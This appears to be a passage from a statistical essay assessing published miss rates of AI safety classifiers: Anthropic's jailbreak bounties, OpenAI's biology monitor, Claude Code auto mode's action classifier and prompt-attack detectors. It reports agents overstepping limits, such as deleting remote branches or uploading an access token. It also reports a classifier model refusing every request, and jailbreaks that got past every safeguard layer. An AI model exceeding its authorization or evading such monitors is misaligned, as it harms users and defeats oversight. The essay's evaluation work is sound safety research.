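Anthropic had tested the earlier prototype with a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. It invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part. They received ten forbidden questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got all ten answered. Anthropic estimates that they spent 4,720 hours in total trying to break the prototype, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

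The attackers submitted 113 reports. None contained answers to all ten questions, even when an answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. Nine reports met that threshold on more than six questions. Some of the scores probably overstate how much help the attackers got, because the automatic grader gave points for long technical answers that happened to mention the right things.

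This is a strong result against a large and motivated group, but the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic. The chance that ten randomly chosen ordinary conversations would all get through such a filter is $0.56^{10}$, or 0.3%, so attackers had to do more than look harmless. Arefusal rate that high would make the prototype impractical to deploy, so the 4,720 hours of attacks are weak evidence about the classifiers that Anthropic could deploy.

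Anthropic replayed a random tenth of the attackers' prompts to see which parts of the system had stopped them. Against Claude with its ordinary training, 14% succeeded. Adding the prompt classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the answer classifier reduced it to 0.5%. Dividing 0.5 by 14, as before, gives a miss rate of about 3.6% on the prompts that needed catching. An improved version of the classifiers did better on these prompts while refusing only about 1.74% of ordinary traffic, though Anthropic warned that the comparison might not be representative because nobody had been attacking the improved version.

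In February 2025 Anthropic opened a public demo with eight questions about chemical weapons. Over seven days, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking it. Four of them got answers to all eight questions. Anthropic judged that one of the four had used a universal jailbreak and that another had come close.

The counts alone don't show that the demo system was weaker than the prototype. If universal jailbreaks turned up at a constant rate per hour of effort, finding none in 4,720 hours would be consistent with a rate as high as about one every 1,600 hours, by the rule of three. The demo's rate of one in 3,700 hours is well below that limit.

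The rate was probably not constant, though. All four successes came on the sixth and seventh days, which suggests that the attackers were learning, although a cash prize announced on the third day may also have helped. If the demo had closed after five days, Anthropic could have reported a record about as clean as the prototype's.

Attacking the demo was also easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to test it in a laboratory. And Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in deployment it could have investigated suspicious users and fixed weaknesses as they appeared.

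### One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the next generation of classifiers, which are still trained on synthetic examples. They read a question and its answer together, since an answer can look innocent on its own. To save money, the final system checks all traffic with a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the model it monitors. Only exchanges that the probe flags as suspicious go to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

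To compare designs quickly, Anthropic tested them on about 7,000 exchanges written by red teamers whose data it had never used in training. Holding out all of a red teamer's exchanges is a stricter test than holding out individual prompts, because one person's attacks tend to resemble each other. The best probe let through about 1.4% of these exchanges at a threshold that refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

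That 1.4% is the share of *attempts* that succeeded, and it equals the miss rate only if every attempt would have worked on an unguarded model. If only 14% would have worked, as in the replay of the 2025 prompts, the miss rate would be 10%. The exchanges were also a fixed collection, so the attackers were not responding to the probe. And when Anthropic combined the probe with other classifiers, it chose the weights that did best on these same exchanges. (Equal weights did nearly as well, so this probably made little difference.)

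The main evidence comes from new bounties, in which people attacked each system directly. Anthropic counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got more than five of eight questions answered with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. It divided this count by the number of queries red teamers sent. The 95% intervals below are exact and treat vulnerabilities as independent events.

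| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, prompt and answer read separately | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 1.0 to 3.2 |
| One classifier reading both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 to 3.2 |
| Two-stage version without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.3 to 2.1 |
| Final system with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 to 2.8 |

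The final system's discovery rate is less than a third of the older one's, and Anthropic calls its robustness the strongest of the four. A simple test shows how little the difference can bear. At the older rate of 13 in 695,000, red teamers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts. The probability of finding one or none is then

$$e^{-3.7}\,(1 + 3.7) \approx 0.12.$$

So a system as vulnerable as the old one would produce a result this good about one time in eight (12%). That figure treats the older rate as known, but the rate is estimated from only 13 events. Allowing for that uncertainty raises the probability to about 15%, and the final system's true rate could be anywhere from a tiny fraction of the older rate to 1.8 times as high. If red teamers had found no vulnerability instead of one, the 12% would have been 2.5%.

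The evidence that reading the question and answer together helped is better. The three newer systems all do this, and together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the older rate. If nothing had improved, the probability of a result at least this favourable would be about 4%. Pooling the systems after seeing the results makes this figure somewhat too low, but the evidence is still stronger than for the final system alone.

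The bounties also changed between systems. For the two-stage and final versions, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, paid less for partial successes and gave attackers sample questions with the grading criteria. It also stopped deducting queries from a credit allowance. The net effect of these changes is hard to guess. The samples probably helped attackers, but ending the deductions may have encouraged them to send more queries for each idea, which would lower the discovery rate even if the classifier stayed the same.

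Anthropic also cites time to discovery as support. The final system's one vulnerability took 30 hours to find, longer than the quickest discovery in any of the other three systems. But the quickest of 13 discoveries will usually take less time than a single discovery, even when the systems are equally hard to break.

In the bounty for the two-stage version, no single jailbreak got all eight questions answered in the detail of an unguarded model. But according to a footnote, expert red teamers working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the same system, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. This finding matters more than any of the rates above, because the bounty measured only the success of the people who joined it. Their 569,000 attempts did not show what other attackers, such as a state weapons programme or a patient expert with good software, could do.

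### What the traffic can reveal

Anthropic also ran the final system in a shadow deployment, where it scored real conversations without blocking any of them. It flagged 0.05% of a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, calls this a refusal rate "on harmless queries". The paper defines it as a share of all queries, which makes it a flag rate. The two are nearly equal if almost everything flagged is harmless, but the difference matters to anyone hoping to learn about misses. Let $b$ be the base rate, $m$ the miss rate and $f$ the false positive rate. Then

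$$\text{flag rate} = b\,(1-m) + (1-b)\,f.$$

The traffic shows the number on the left but none of the three on the right. The invented cases below all have 500 flags in a million exchanges, the rate Anthropic reported.

| Harmful exchanges per million | Caught | Missed | Harmless exchanges flagged | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 490 | 0% |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 450 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 990 | 490 | 99% |

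Reviewers could read the 500 flagged exchanges and count how many were harmful. That would distinguish the second row from the others, but the first and third rows would both show 10 harmful exchanges and 490 false alarms. To tell those two apart, someone has to find harmful exchanges among the 999,500 that the classifier passed.

The 0.05% is an upper limit on the share of all traffic that the classifier wrongly flags, so it is good evidence that the classifier bothers few users. When Anthropic rebuilt the older design for the 2026 comparison, that version refused 0.073% of traffic, which makes the final system's rate about 32% lower. The two intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one. In its summary, Anthropic reports an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, but that earlier figure was an increase in refusals on 5,000 conversations, for classifiers with a different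 constitution.

### When attackers choose the population

All of these tests treat the harmful cases as a population that does not change in response to the classifier. That is reasonable for Redwood's story model, which did not change its sentences after a rejection, but not for human attackers, who do change theirs.

Suppose that 1,000 attackers each choose one of 25 methods at random, and the classifier stops 24 of the methods. Its miss rate is about 4%. If someone then posts the working method on a forum and every attacker uses it, the miss rate rises to 100%, even though the classifier hasn't changed. Once the company blocks that method, the miss rate falls to 0% until somebody finds another that works.

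In the earlier formula for the miss rate, $m(s,t,P)$, the population $P$ was fixed. With adaptive attackers, $P$ depends on the classifier's scores $s$ and threshold $t$, and on time:

$$m_{\text{deployed}} = m\big(s,\; t,\; P_{s,t,\text{time}}\big).$$

A company can accurately measure the miss rate on last month's attacks, but it can't assume that next month's $P$ will be the same, because attackers look for the cases where $m$ is high. Replacing the classifier doesn't solve this, since the new one will attract a new set of attacks. This distribution shift is more severe than a changing mix of topics, and importance weights can't correct for it unless the company knows which attacks people will choose.

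Anthropic's choice of measures responds to this problem by treating attacker effort as more important than a miss rate. This approach is somewhat persuasive, because an attacker with an independent 4.4% chance of success on each try has a better than even chance of getting through at least once in 16 tries. A low miss rate therefore provides little protection against a persistent person. The public might be protected because a novice needs many detailed answers, and getting each one takes time, skill and repeated attempts that the company can notice.

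*Constitutional Classifiers* illustrates this with a model of a project that has 50 steps, all of which must succeed. With an unguarded AI model, each step succeeds with probability 0.95, so the whole project succeeds 7.7% of the time. With the classifiers, the attacker gets a full answer to 60% of the questions and a partial one to the rest, and a partial answer lowers the chance for that step to 0.5. The average chance per step becomes

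$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77,$$

and $0.77^{50}$ is about 2 in a million. A safeguard that still gives full answers to most questions has made the project thousands of times less likely to succeed.

The benefit depends heavily on the steps being independent. Much of it disappears if the attacker can retry a failed step, and a universal jailbreak removes all of it by taking every step back to 0.95. Anthropic calls the model illustrative and lists such weaknesses. The model still explains why the company counts universal jailbreaks and pays little attention to single answers that get through.

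The effort needed to break a classifier also depends on who is attacking it, as the footnote about outside experts shows. Once someone has spent 100 hours developing a jailbreak, others can copy it in almost no time. Many users who ask for something harmful will just type a question, perhaps rephrase it, and give up, without developing an attack. These users are a fairly stable population, so a miss rate is meaningful for them, but none of Anthropic's tests measured it because all of the test cases were deliberate jailbreaks.

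Attacker effort is therefore the better measure for the threat that Anthropic describes, a determined person who needs many answers, as long as the attackers are described too. A company that also wants to know how much casual misuse its classifier misses needs to measure that separately.

### OpenAI's biology monitor

OpenAI uses a similar two-stage design against biological weapons, described in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then decides whether their content is dangerous. OpenAI has published recall figures (one minus the miss rate) for both stages.

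| Stage | What it has to catch | Test cases | Recall | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Anything about biology | Prompts and answers resembling real traffic, with synthetic labels | 96.0% | 4.0% |
| Reasoning monitor | Weapons content and risky dual-use biology | Past misses and borderline cases, labelled by biology experts | 83.8% | 16.2% |

The topic classifier looks better, but OpenAI largely determined its recall by setting the threshold so that it would be at least 95% on this kind of data. The labels were synthetic too, so the figure measures agreement with an automatic labeller. It also covers all biology requests, most of which are presumably homework, medicine and ordinary research. Dangerous requests might be easier to recognise as biology than the average question, or much harder if someone has carefully disguised them.

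The reasoning monitor's 16.2% is closer to a miss rate for harm, but OpenAI deliberately made the test set difficult, and it includes jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. The figure is therefore not the share of all dangerous biology that gets through, and may overstate it. It could also understate that share if OpenAI's engineers improved the monitor by studying these misses, because the monitor may then do better on them than on failures that nobody has found yet.

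Multiplying the two recalls gives the recall of the whole system, 80%, only if the topic classifier caught 96% of *dangerous* biology and the reasoning monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous cases passed on to it. Neither test measured that. OpenAI also doesn't give the size of either test set, so readers can't calculate confidence intervals for the figures.

A month later, OpenAI reprinted the same figures in the GPT-5 system card. It had run no new tests of the two stages, because the monitoring models were the same. However, the reasoning monitor reads what the guarded model writes, and that model was new, so the monitor could receive a different mix of answers even if users asked the same questions.

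The GPT-5 card also includes evidence from human red teamers, who submitted 277 reports of successful jailbreaks from 28,367 attempts on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan. OpenAI sorted the reports into six groups and checked ten examples from each. The monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and OpenAI judged the other two to be harmless answers that the grading had wrongly counted as successes.

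That leaves 58 attacks, all of which the monitor caught. If they were independent, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate for such attacks would be about 5%. If all the attacks in a group always succeed or fail together, there are only six independent cases and the bound is 39%. The right bound is probably between the two. OpenAI says the monitor "would have" blocked these attacks, which suggests that OpenAI ran it on recorded attacks afterwards. If so, the red teamers could not learn from its decisions on those examples.

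The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, did get to study the monitor, because OpenAI gave it prototype versions of the safeguards along with the content policy and the monitor's written reasoning. Most of the jailbreaks it found got past GPT-5's own refusals but triggered the monitor, much like Gray Swan's. One evaded every layer. OpenAI replied that anyone developing that jailbreak in practice would have set off many flags and eventually lost their account, and that it was fixing the gap.

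In 2026 OpenAI was still asking outsiders to look for such failures. Its system card for GPT-5.5 announces another bounty for a single jailbreak strategy that can pass a series of biosafety challenges. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested versions of the model before release, but with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. It concluded that the model itself had stronger guardrails than its predecessor, but remained uncertain whether the safeguards would hold against a highly motivated user.

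## Claude Code's auto mode: real incidents beside synthetic ones

None of the tests of weapons safeguards measured a miss rate on real misuse. Anthropic has published separate miss rates on real and synthetic cases for a different harm, the damage its own coding agent can do.

Claude Code is a program in which Claude edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. It used to ask for permission before most actions. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users approved 93% of these requests, and it worried that many had stopped reading them. In auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Auto mode launched on 24 March (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*) and has since become the default on every plan.

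The classifier mostly has to catch "overeager" actions, in which the agent is trying to help but goes further than the user would have allowed. In incidents Anthropic logged, one agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, and another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

At launch, the classifier was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general-purpose model following written instructions. Anthropic did not train it on a set of harmful examples, unlike the Constitutional Classifiers. The case is therefore evidence about testing classifiers on synthetic examples, not about training them on such examples.

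### How auto mode approves or blocks an action

The classifier does not check file reads or searches. It also does not check edits to files inside the project folder, because the user can review those later through version control. It checks nearly everything else, including shell commands and web requests.

The classifier works in two stages. First, a fast filter makes a yes-or-no decision on whether to block an action, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. The action runs if the filter allows it. Otherwise, the same model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude gets the reason and can look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user takes over.

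Let $m_1$ be the share of harmful actions that the fast filter lets through, and $m_2$ the share of the remaining harmful actions that the reasoning stage then clears. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the shares of harmless actions that each stage wrongly flags, with $f_2$ counted only among those the filter has flagged. Then

$$m = m_1 + (1-m_1)\,m_2, \qquad f = f_1 f_2.$$

The classifier misses a harmful action if either stage makes a mistake, but it blocks a harmless action only if both do. Adding the reasoning stage can therefore only lower the false positive rate and raise the miss rate.

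Both stages see the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the classifier to allow a command, and removes the results of earlier commands so that hostile text in a file can't influence the classifier. Without this information, if the agent cancels a job abc123 that the user never mentioned, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it.

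### Nine misses in 52 real cases

Anthropic tested the classifier on real overeager actions, synthetic attempts at data exfiltration (sending private data somewhere it shouldn't go), and ordinary actions Claude Code took in Anthropic employees' sessions. The intervals below are exact and treat the cases as independent.

| Test set | Cases | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages | 95% interval, both stages |
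|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% | 8% to 30% |
| Synthetic data exfiltration | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% | 4.3% to 7.3% |
| Employees' ordinary traffic | 10,000 | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% to 0.5% |

The classifier missed 9 of the 52 real actions, or 17%. If its true miss rate on such actions were 5.7%, as on the synthetic set, it would miss nine or more about one time in 400. The gap is therefore probably not due to chance, but its size is very uncertain because there are so few real cases.

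Putting the figures into the formula shows that the reasoning stage caused misses by clearing harmful actions that the filter had correctly flagged. It cleared about 11% of these on the real actions, against about 4% on the synthetic set. It also cleared about 95% of the false alarms, which makes the product usable.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it sometimes treated a remark like "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the shared history, which the user had not asked for. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

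No whole number of misses in 52 cases gives the fast filter's 6.6%, since three misses would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. Anthropic doesn't explain the figure in its article. It could be an average over repeated runs, or it could come from a slightly different set of cases (four misses in 61 is 6.6%). If the 17% has the same origin, "nine misses" is only approximately right, but the interval would still be wide.

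### What the gap can't tell us

Anthropic's figures don't establish that synthetic tests make a classifier look three times better than it is, because the real and synthetic cases involved different types of behaviour. A fair comparison would use real and synthetic cases of the same type. Doing this for both types would require four results, and Anthropic's figures provide two.

| Behaviour | Real cases | Synthetic cases |
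|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions | 17% missed | Not reported |
| Data exfiltration | Not reported | 5.7% missed |

The behaviours differ in how much the classifier must infer about what the user wanted. Hardly any request could justify sending passwords to an unknown website, so the classifier can often block that command without knowing the user's intent, but it needs to know the intent to judge whether "clean up my branches" permits deleting a particular branch. On the other hand, many of the synthetic exfiltration attempts were disguised, which should have made them harder to catch. The miss rate for real exfiltration might be above or below 5.7%.

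The real cases came only from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes actions that nobody noticed. All of those sessions were by Anthropic employees, whose projects and habits may not resemble those of the company's customers.

Anthropic also used the 52 cases to tune the fast filter and to compare versions of the classifier when deciding what information to give it, so they were not a held-out set. The miss rate on similar new incidents could therefore be higher than 17%, though with 52 cases the sampling error may well be larger than the bias from reusing them.

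The 0.4% false positive rate is easier to interpret because it was measured on 10,000 ordinary actions. But Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone checked those actions for harm, so 0.4% may just be the share of actions that the classifier flagged, whether rightly or wrongly.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the evidence behind the August decision to make auto mode the default for most paying subscribers. The question had changed from how much the classifier misses to whether it misses more than people do.

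Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to work in a test environment. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

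The testers blocked 143 commands and missed 86%, while the classifier blocked 937 and missed 116, or 11%. Readers can work out the overlap between the two from the published counts.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

This is strong evidence that the classifier beats an inattentive reviewer at catching obvious dangers. The testers caught only six dangerous commands that the classifier missed. They also got worse with repetition, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed flat.

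The evidence is weaker for developers working on something they care about, because a tester in an artificial project has little to lose by clicking "approve". Anthropic points out that real users approve 97% of requests, but that rate doesn't measure how many dangerous commands they let through. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 3% of requests deserved a refusal.

If the commands were independent, 116 misses in 1,053 give an exact confidence interval of roughly 9% to 13% for the miss rate. Anthropic doesn't report how many distinct commands the research company used. If there were only 20, and the classifier always gave the same verdict on the same command, the test would be only as informative as 20 cases, and the interval would run from about 1% to 32%.

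The table also shows how much a test set can depend on what people notice. The classifier missed 6 of the 143 commands that testers blocked (4%) and 12% of those they approved. Its miss rate on the full set was almost three times what it would have been on a test set made only of commands these testers blocked.

### Attacks that Anthropic never saw

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks testing auto mode for Anthropic. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The three datasets of attacks covered data exfiltration, safety-related threats and a broad range of other failures. Apollo gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tested the new version on a set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to.

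On that held-out set, the new version caught about half the attacks the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across the shared and held-out attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The 7% is therefore not a held-out miss rate, since it includes attacks that Anthropic had studied. Anthropic doesn't give a separate rate for the held-out set, but the other figures allow a rough estimate. If the old version also missed 12% of the held-out attacks, the new one missed about

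$$0.5 \times 12\% + 0.02 \times 88\% = 7.8\%.$$

This is close to 7%, which supports Anthropic's view that the changes help against new attacks as well as the ones it had seen. However, Apollo wrote both sets, and its testers may have favoured similar ideas in each, so the result is weaker evidence about attacks by other people or kinds of harm that Apollo did not include. Anthropic doesn't report the number of attacks, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval.

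Anthropic cautions that the 7% "should not be taken as the miss rate on real traffic", and describes the attacks as more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The real miss rate is not necessarily lower, because a well-meant action that slightly exceeds a vague request may be harder to recognise than data theft. The March results are consistent with this.

A company called Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But Anthropic also reports that only 0.09% succeeded against its latest models with auto mode switched off, which is about two in 2,160 if each of the three models faced all 720 attempts. Because the models resisted nearly all of the attacks without auto mode, the classifier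 had almost none left to catch. The test is therefore good evidence that the whole system resists those attacks, but very weak evidence about the classifier's miss rate.

### Harm in sessions already under suspicion

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model judge scored the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a production database. It separately scored how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

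Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages count only harm that happened, not harmful actions that a person or the classifier stopped, so they are not miss rates. They also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose manual approval and auto mode each had 63 seriously harmful sessions in every 100,000, and the safety systems flagged all of them. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total but 2,625 auto mode sessions, the percentages would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though harm was equally common.

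Anthropic doesn't report how often its systems flagged each type of session, so this explanation can't be ruled out. Users also chose their own mode, and people who keep manual approval may do so because they work on riskier systems. The comparison is consistent with auto mode reducing harm, but the experiment with planted commands is stronger evidence because the testers and the classifier judged the same commands.

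### AmPermBench's vague requests

The highest published miss rate for auto mode comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside Anthropic. The researchers built AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 requests that a developer might make. Each asks the agent to cancel computing jobs, delete old files from storage, delete branches or restart services. The researchers varied how specific the request was, how many items it might cover and how much was at stake. For each request, they listed the items the agent was allowed to change.

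The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, worked in a simulated environment and attempted 253 actions that changed something. A model judge compared each action with the list. A person checked 50 of the judge's labels and agreed with 44. Reversing the other six would have changed the overall miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points.

Auto mode let through 115 of 142 unsafe actions, or 81%. The interval, which accounts for several actions coming from one request, is 74% to 87%. The 81% includes both actions the classifier wrongly allowed and actions it never checked.

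| | Unsafe actions | Let through | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| File edits that skip the classifier | 51 | 51 | 100% |
| Actions that the classifier judged | 91 | 64 | 70% |
| All | 142 | 115 | 81% |

The last row matters to users because a harmful edit does the same damage whether or not a classifier checked it. But the file edits partly reflect how the researchers built the simulation. For instance, they represented cloud storage as a file in the project folder, and the agent often edited that file when it couldn't find the proper command for deleting a stored object. Editing a local file would usually delete nothing from real cloud storage. The gap matters more in projects where local files do control running systems, as Ji and colleagues argue. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, most edits in the working folder still skip the classifier, but edits to certain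 protected files don't.

The classifier let through 70% of the unsafe actions it judged and blocked 32% of the safe ones, so it did no better than blocking actions at random. In Anthropic's test, the same classifier had wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, so its false positive rate was about 80 times higher here.

Auto mode did little for the overall outcome either. Without it, the agent completed 38 of the 128 tasks safely, and with it, 42.

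Ji and colleagues warn that their benchmark is a stress test and that its rates should not be applied to ordinary use. They also describe Anthropic's 17% as a rate on "production traffic", but it comes from the 52 selected cases. Anthropic has not published a miss rate on a random sample of traffic.

### Rules that the user never stated

In November 2026, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same 128 tasks on a newer version of Claude Code, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the classifier, and on two competing products (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*). Claude Code's classifier missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%) and blocked 19 of 52 permitted ones (37%).

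The drop from 70% to 54% is not good evidence of improvement. With only 24 cases, the exact confidence interval for the 54% runs from 33% to 74%. The agent was also a newer model, so the classifier was judging different actions. The classifier's verdicts vary between runs too. When the researchers resubmitted the same 24 actions, it missed 10 in one run and 16 in another. The earlier formula for the miss rate gives each case a fixed score, but a language model can approve a command once and block it the next time. The miss rate is therefore an average over possible verdicts as well as cases, and a single run gives a noisier estimate of it.

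Yang and colleagues then examined the labels and found that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in the results of earlier commands. For example, the benchmark might forbid deleting a colleague's files when the request only asked the agent to delete old files for certain tickets. Ji and colleagues had described their labels as a mechanical application of what each request permits, but their templates support the later criticism. The broadest version of the job requests changes "my stale jobs" to "the stale jobs" without changing the list of permitted jobs.

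To test whether the missing rules mattered, Yang and colleagues added a sentence to each request saying whose items the agent could change and where. They gave the classifier the same recorded actions with and without this sentence. Claude Code's misses fell from 16 of 24 to 2 of 24 (67% to 8%), and its false positive rate fell from 42% to 2%. So the classifier can apply a stated rule well. But the sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, and real users would probably write less complete ones.

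This doesn't fully excuse the original misses. A colleague whose files disappear is harmed even if nobody told the agent to leave them alone. Anthropic also designed the classifier to treat whatever the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user approves it, so the agent should stop and ask when no rule covers its choice. Anthropic's March article gives very similar requests, "clean up old branches" and "cancel my job", as examples of cases that auto mode would block.

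Some of the remaining errors occur because the classifier isn't given the information it needs. For example, a command to cancel a job may contain only a number, while the owner's name appears in the result of an earlier command. Yang and colleagues tested this with nine models, including Claude Code's own classifier model, using a procedure adapted from one of the competing products. Once the rules were explicit, giving the models those earlier results cut their miss rate on job cancellations from 60% to 4%. Anthropic withholds the same information to protect the classifier from hostile text, so lowering this miss rate might raise another.

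With Claude Opus 5.5, a more powerful classifier, misses fell to 1 of 24. The drop was misleading because the model had refused to answer every request at the reasoning stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false positives rose from 23 to 134.

Stating the rules also changed what the agents did. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the extra sentence, none attempted an out-of-scope action, so there were no harmful cases for calculating a miss rate. Similarly, *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) reports that removing a consent statement from its test prompts raised Claude Code's rate of overeager behaviour from 0% to 17.1%. (This figure measures the agent's behaviour and is unrelated to the classifier's 17% miss rate.) How people write their requests therefore affects both which harmful actions reach the classifier and how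 many of them it catches.

### From 6% to 81%

The published miss rates for auto mode now cover most of the possible range.

| Harmful actions tested | Date of test or report | Number | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data exfiltration | March 2026 | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Apollo's synthetic attacks, after changes | August 2026 | Not given | 7% |
| AmPermBench, rules stated | November 2026 | 24 | 8% |
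| Planted dangerous commands | August 2026 | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real overeager actions | March 2026 | 52 | 17% |
| AmPermBench, newer version | November 2026 | 24 | 54% |
| AmPermBench, actions the classifier judged | April 2026 | 91 | 70% |
| AmPermBench, all actions | April 2026 | 142 | 81% |

All of these figures can be correct, because they describe different harmful actions and, in some cases, different versions of the product. The miss rate is low when a command looks dangerous regardless of what the user wanted, or when the user has stated the limits, and high when the classifier has to infer what the user would have allowed. Whether the cases were real or synthetic doesn't explain the differences, since synthetic tests produced both the lowest and the highest rates, with the real incidents in between.

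The overall miss rate in real use depends on how often each kind of harmful action occurs, which none of these tests measured. If 90% of harmful actions resembled Anthropic's 52 incidents and 10% resembled AmPermBench's, the miss rate based on the March and April figures would be $0.9 \times 17\% + 0.1 \times 81\% = 23\%$. With an even split, it would be 49%.

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant published figure for a developer who uses auto mode on ordinary work, because it is the only one based on harmful actions that an agent attempted while doing real work. It would hold today only if the developer's agent makes the same sorts of mistakes as the agents at Anthropic did in early 2026 and the classifier catches them as often. Newer models have since replaced both the agent and the classifier. Anthropic said in March that it would keep adding real incidents to its test set, but its August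 article gives no new miss rate for them.

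## Prompt-attack detectors tested on datasets they had never seen

Prompt-attack detectors look for jailbreaks, prompt injections and openly harmful requests, and developers often train them on several public datasets at once. The choice of test cases can affect these detectors' test results almost as much as it affected auto mode's, even when the classifier and the pool of examples stay the same.

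Developers usually test a classifier on items held out at random. In five-fold cross-validation, they shuffle all the datasets together, split the pool into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set. No test item appears in training, but thousands of items from the same dataset do, often with the same formatting and authors, so this method estimates the error rate on more cases from familiar sources. Leave-one-dataset-out testing estimates the error rate on a source that is new to the classifier. Developers train on all the datasets except one, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each dataset.

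### Eighteen datasets, left out one at a time

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) compared the two methods on 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Some datasets contain jailbreaks or blunt requests for harmful content. Others contain emails with hidden instructions, or attempts to trick a model into revealing a password. Five contain only harmless text, such as business emails from Enron. The main classifier was a probe that read the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, at the end of each user message.

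Fomin's main measure was AUROC, the chance that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. A perfect classifier has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The probe's AUROC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 when Fomin left out whole datasets, so the chance of ranking a pair wrongly rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. For probes on three other models, AUROC fell from above 0.99 to between 0.83 and 0.92.

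Six of the datasets came with their own test sets, which allows a comparison for each.

| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy with the same dataset in training | Accuracy with the dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | Attacks and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | Password extraction, all attacks | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | Attacks and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Business email, all harmless | 99.2% | 82.6% |
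| deepset | Attacks and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | Attacks and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two columns use somewhat different samples, so the losses are approximate. Every Mosscap prompt is an attack, so the miss rate on Mosscap is one minus the accuracy. It rose from 0.5% to 20.6%.

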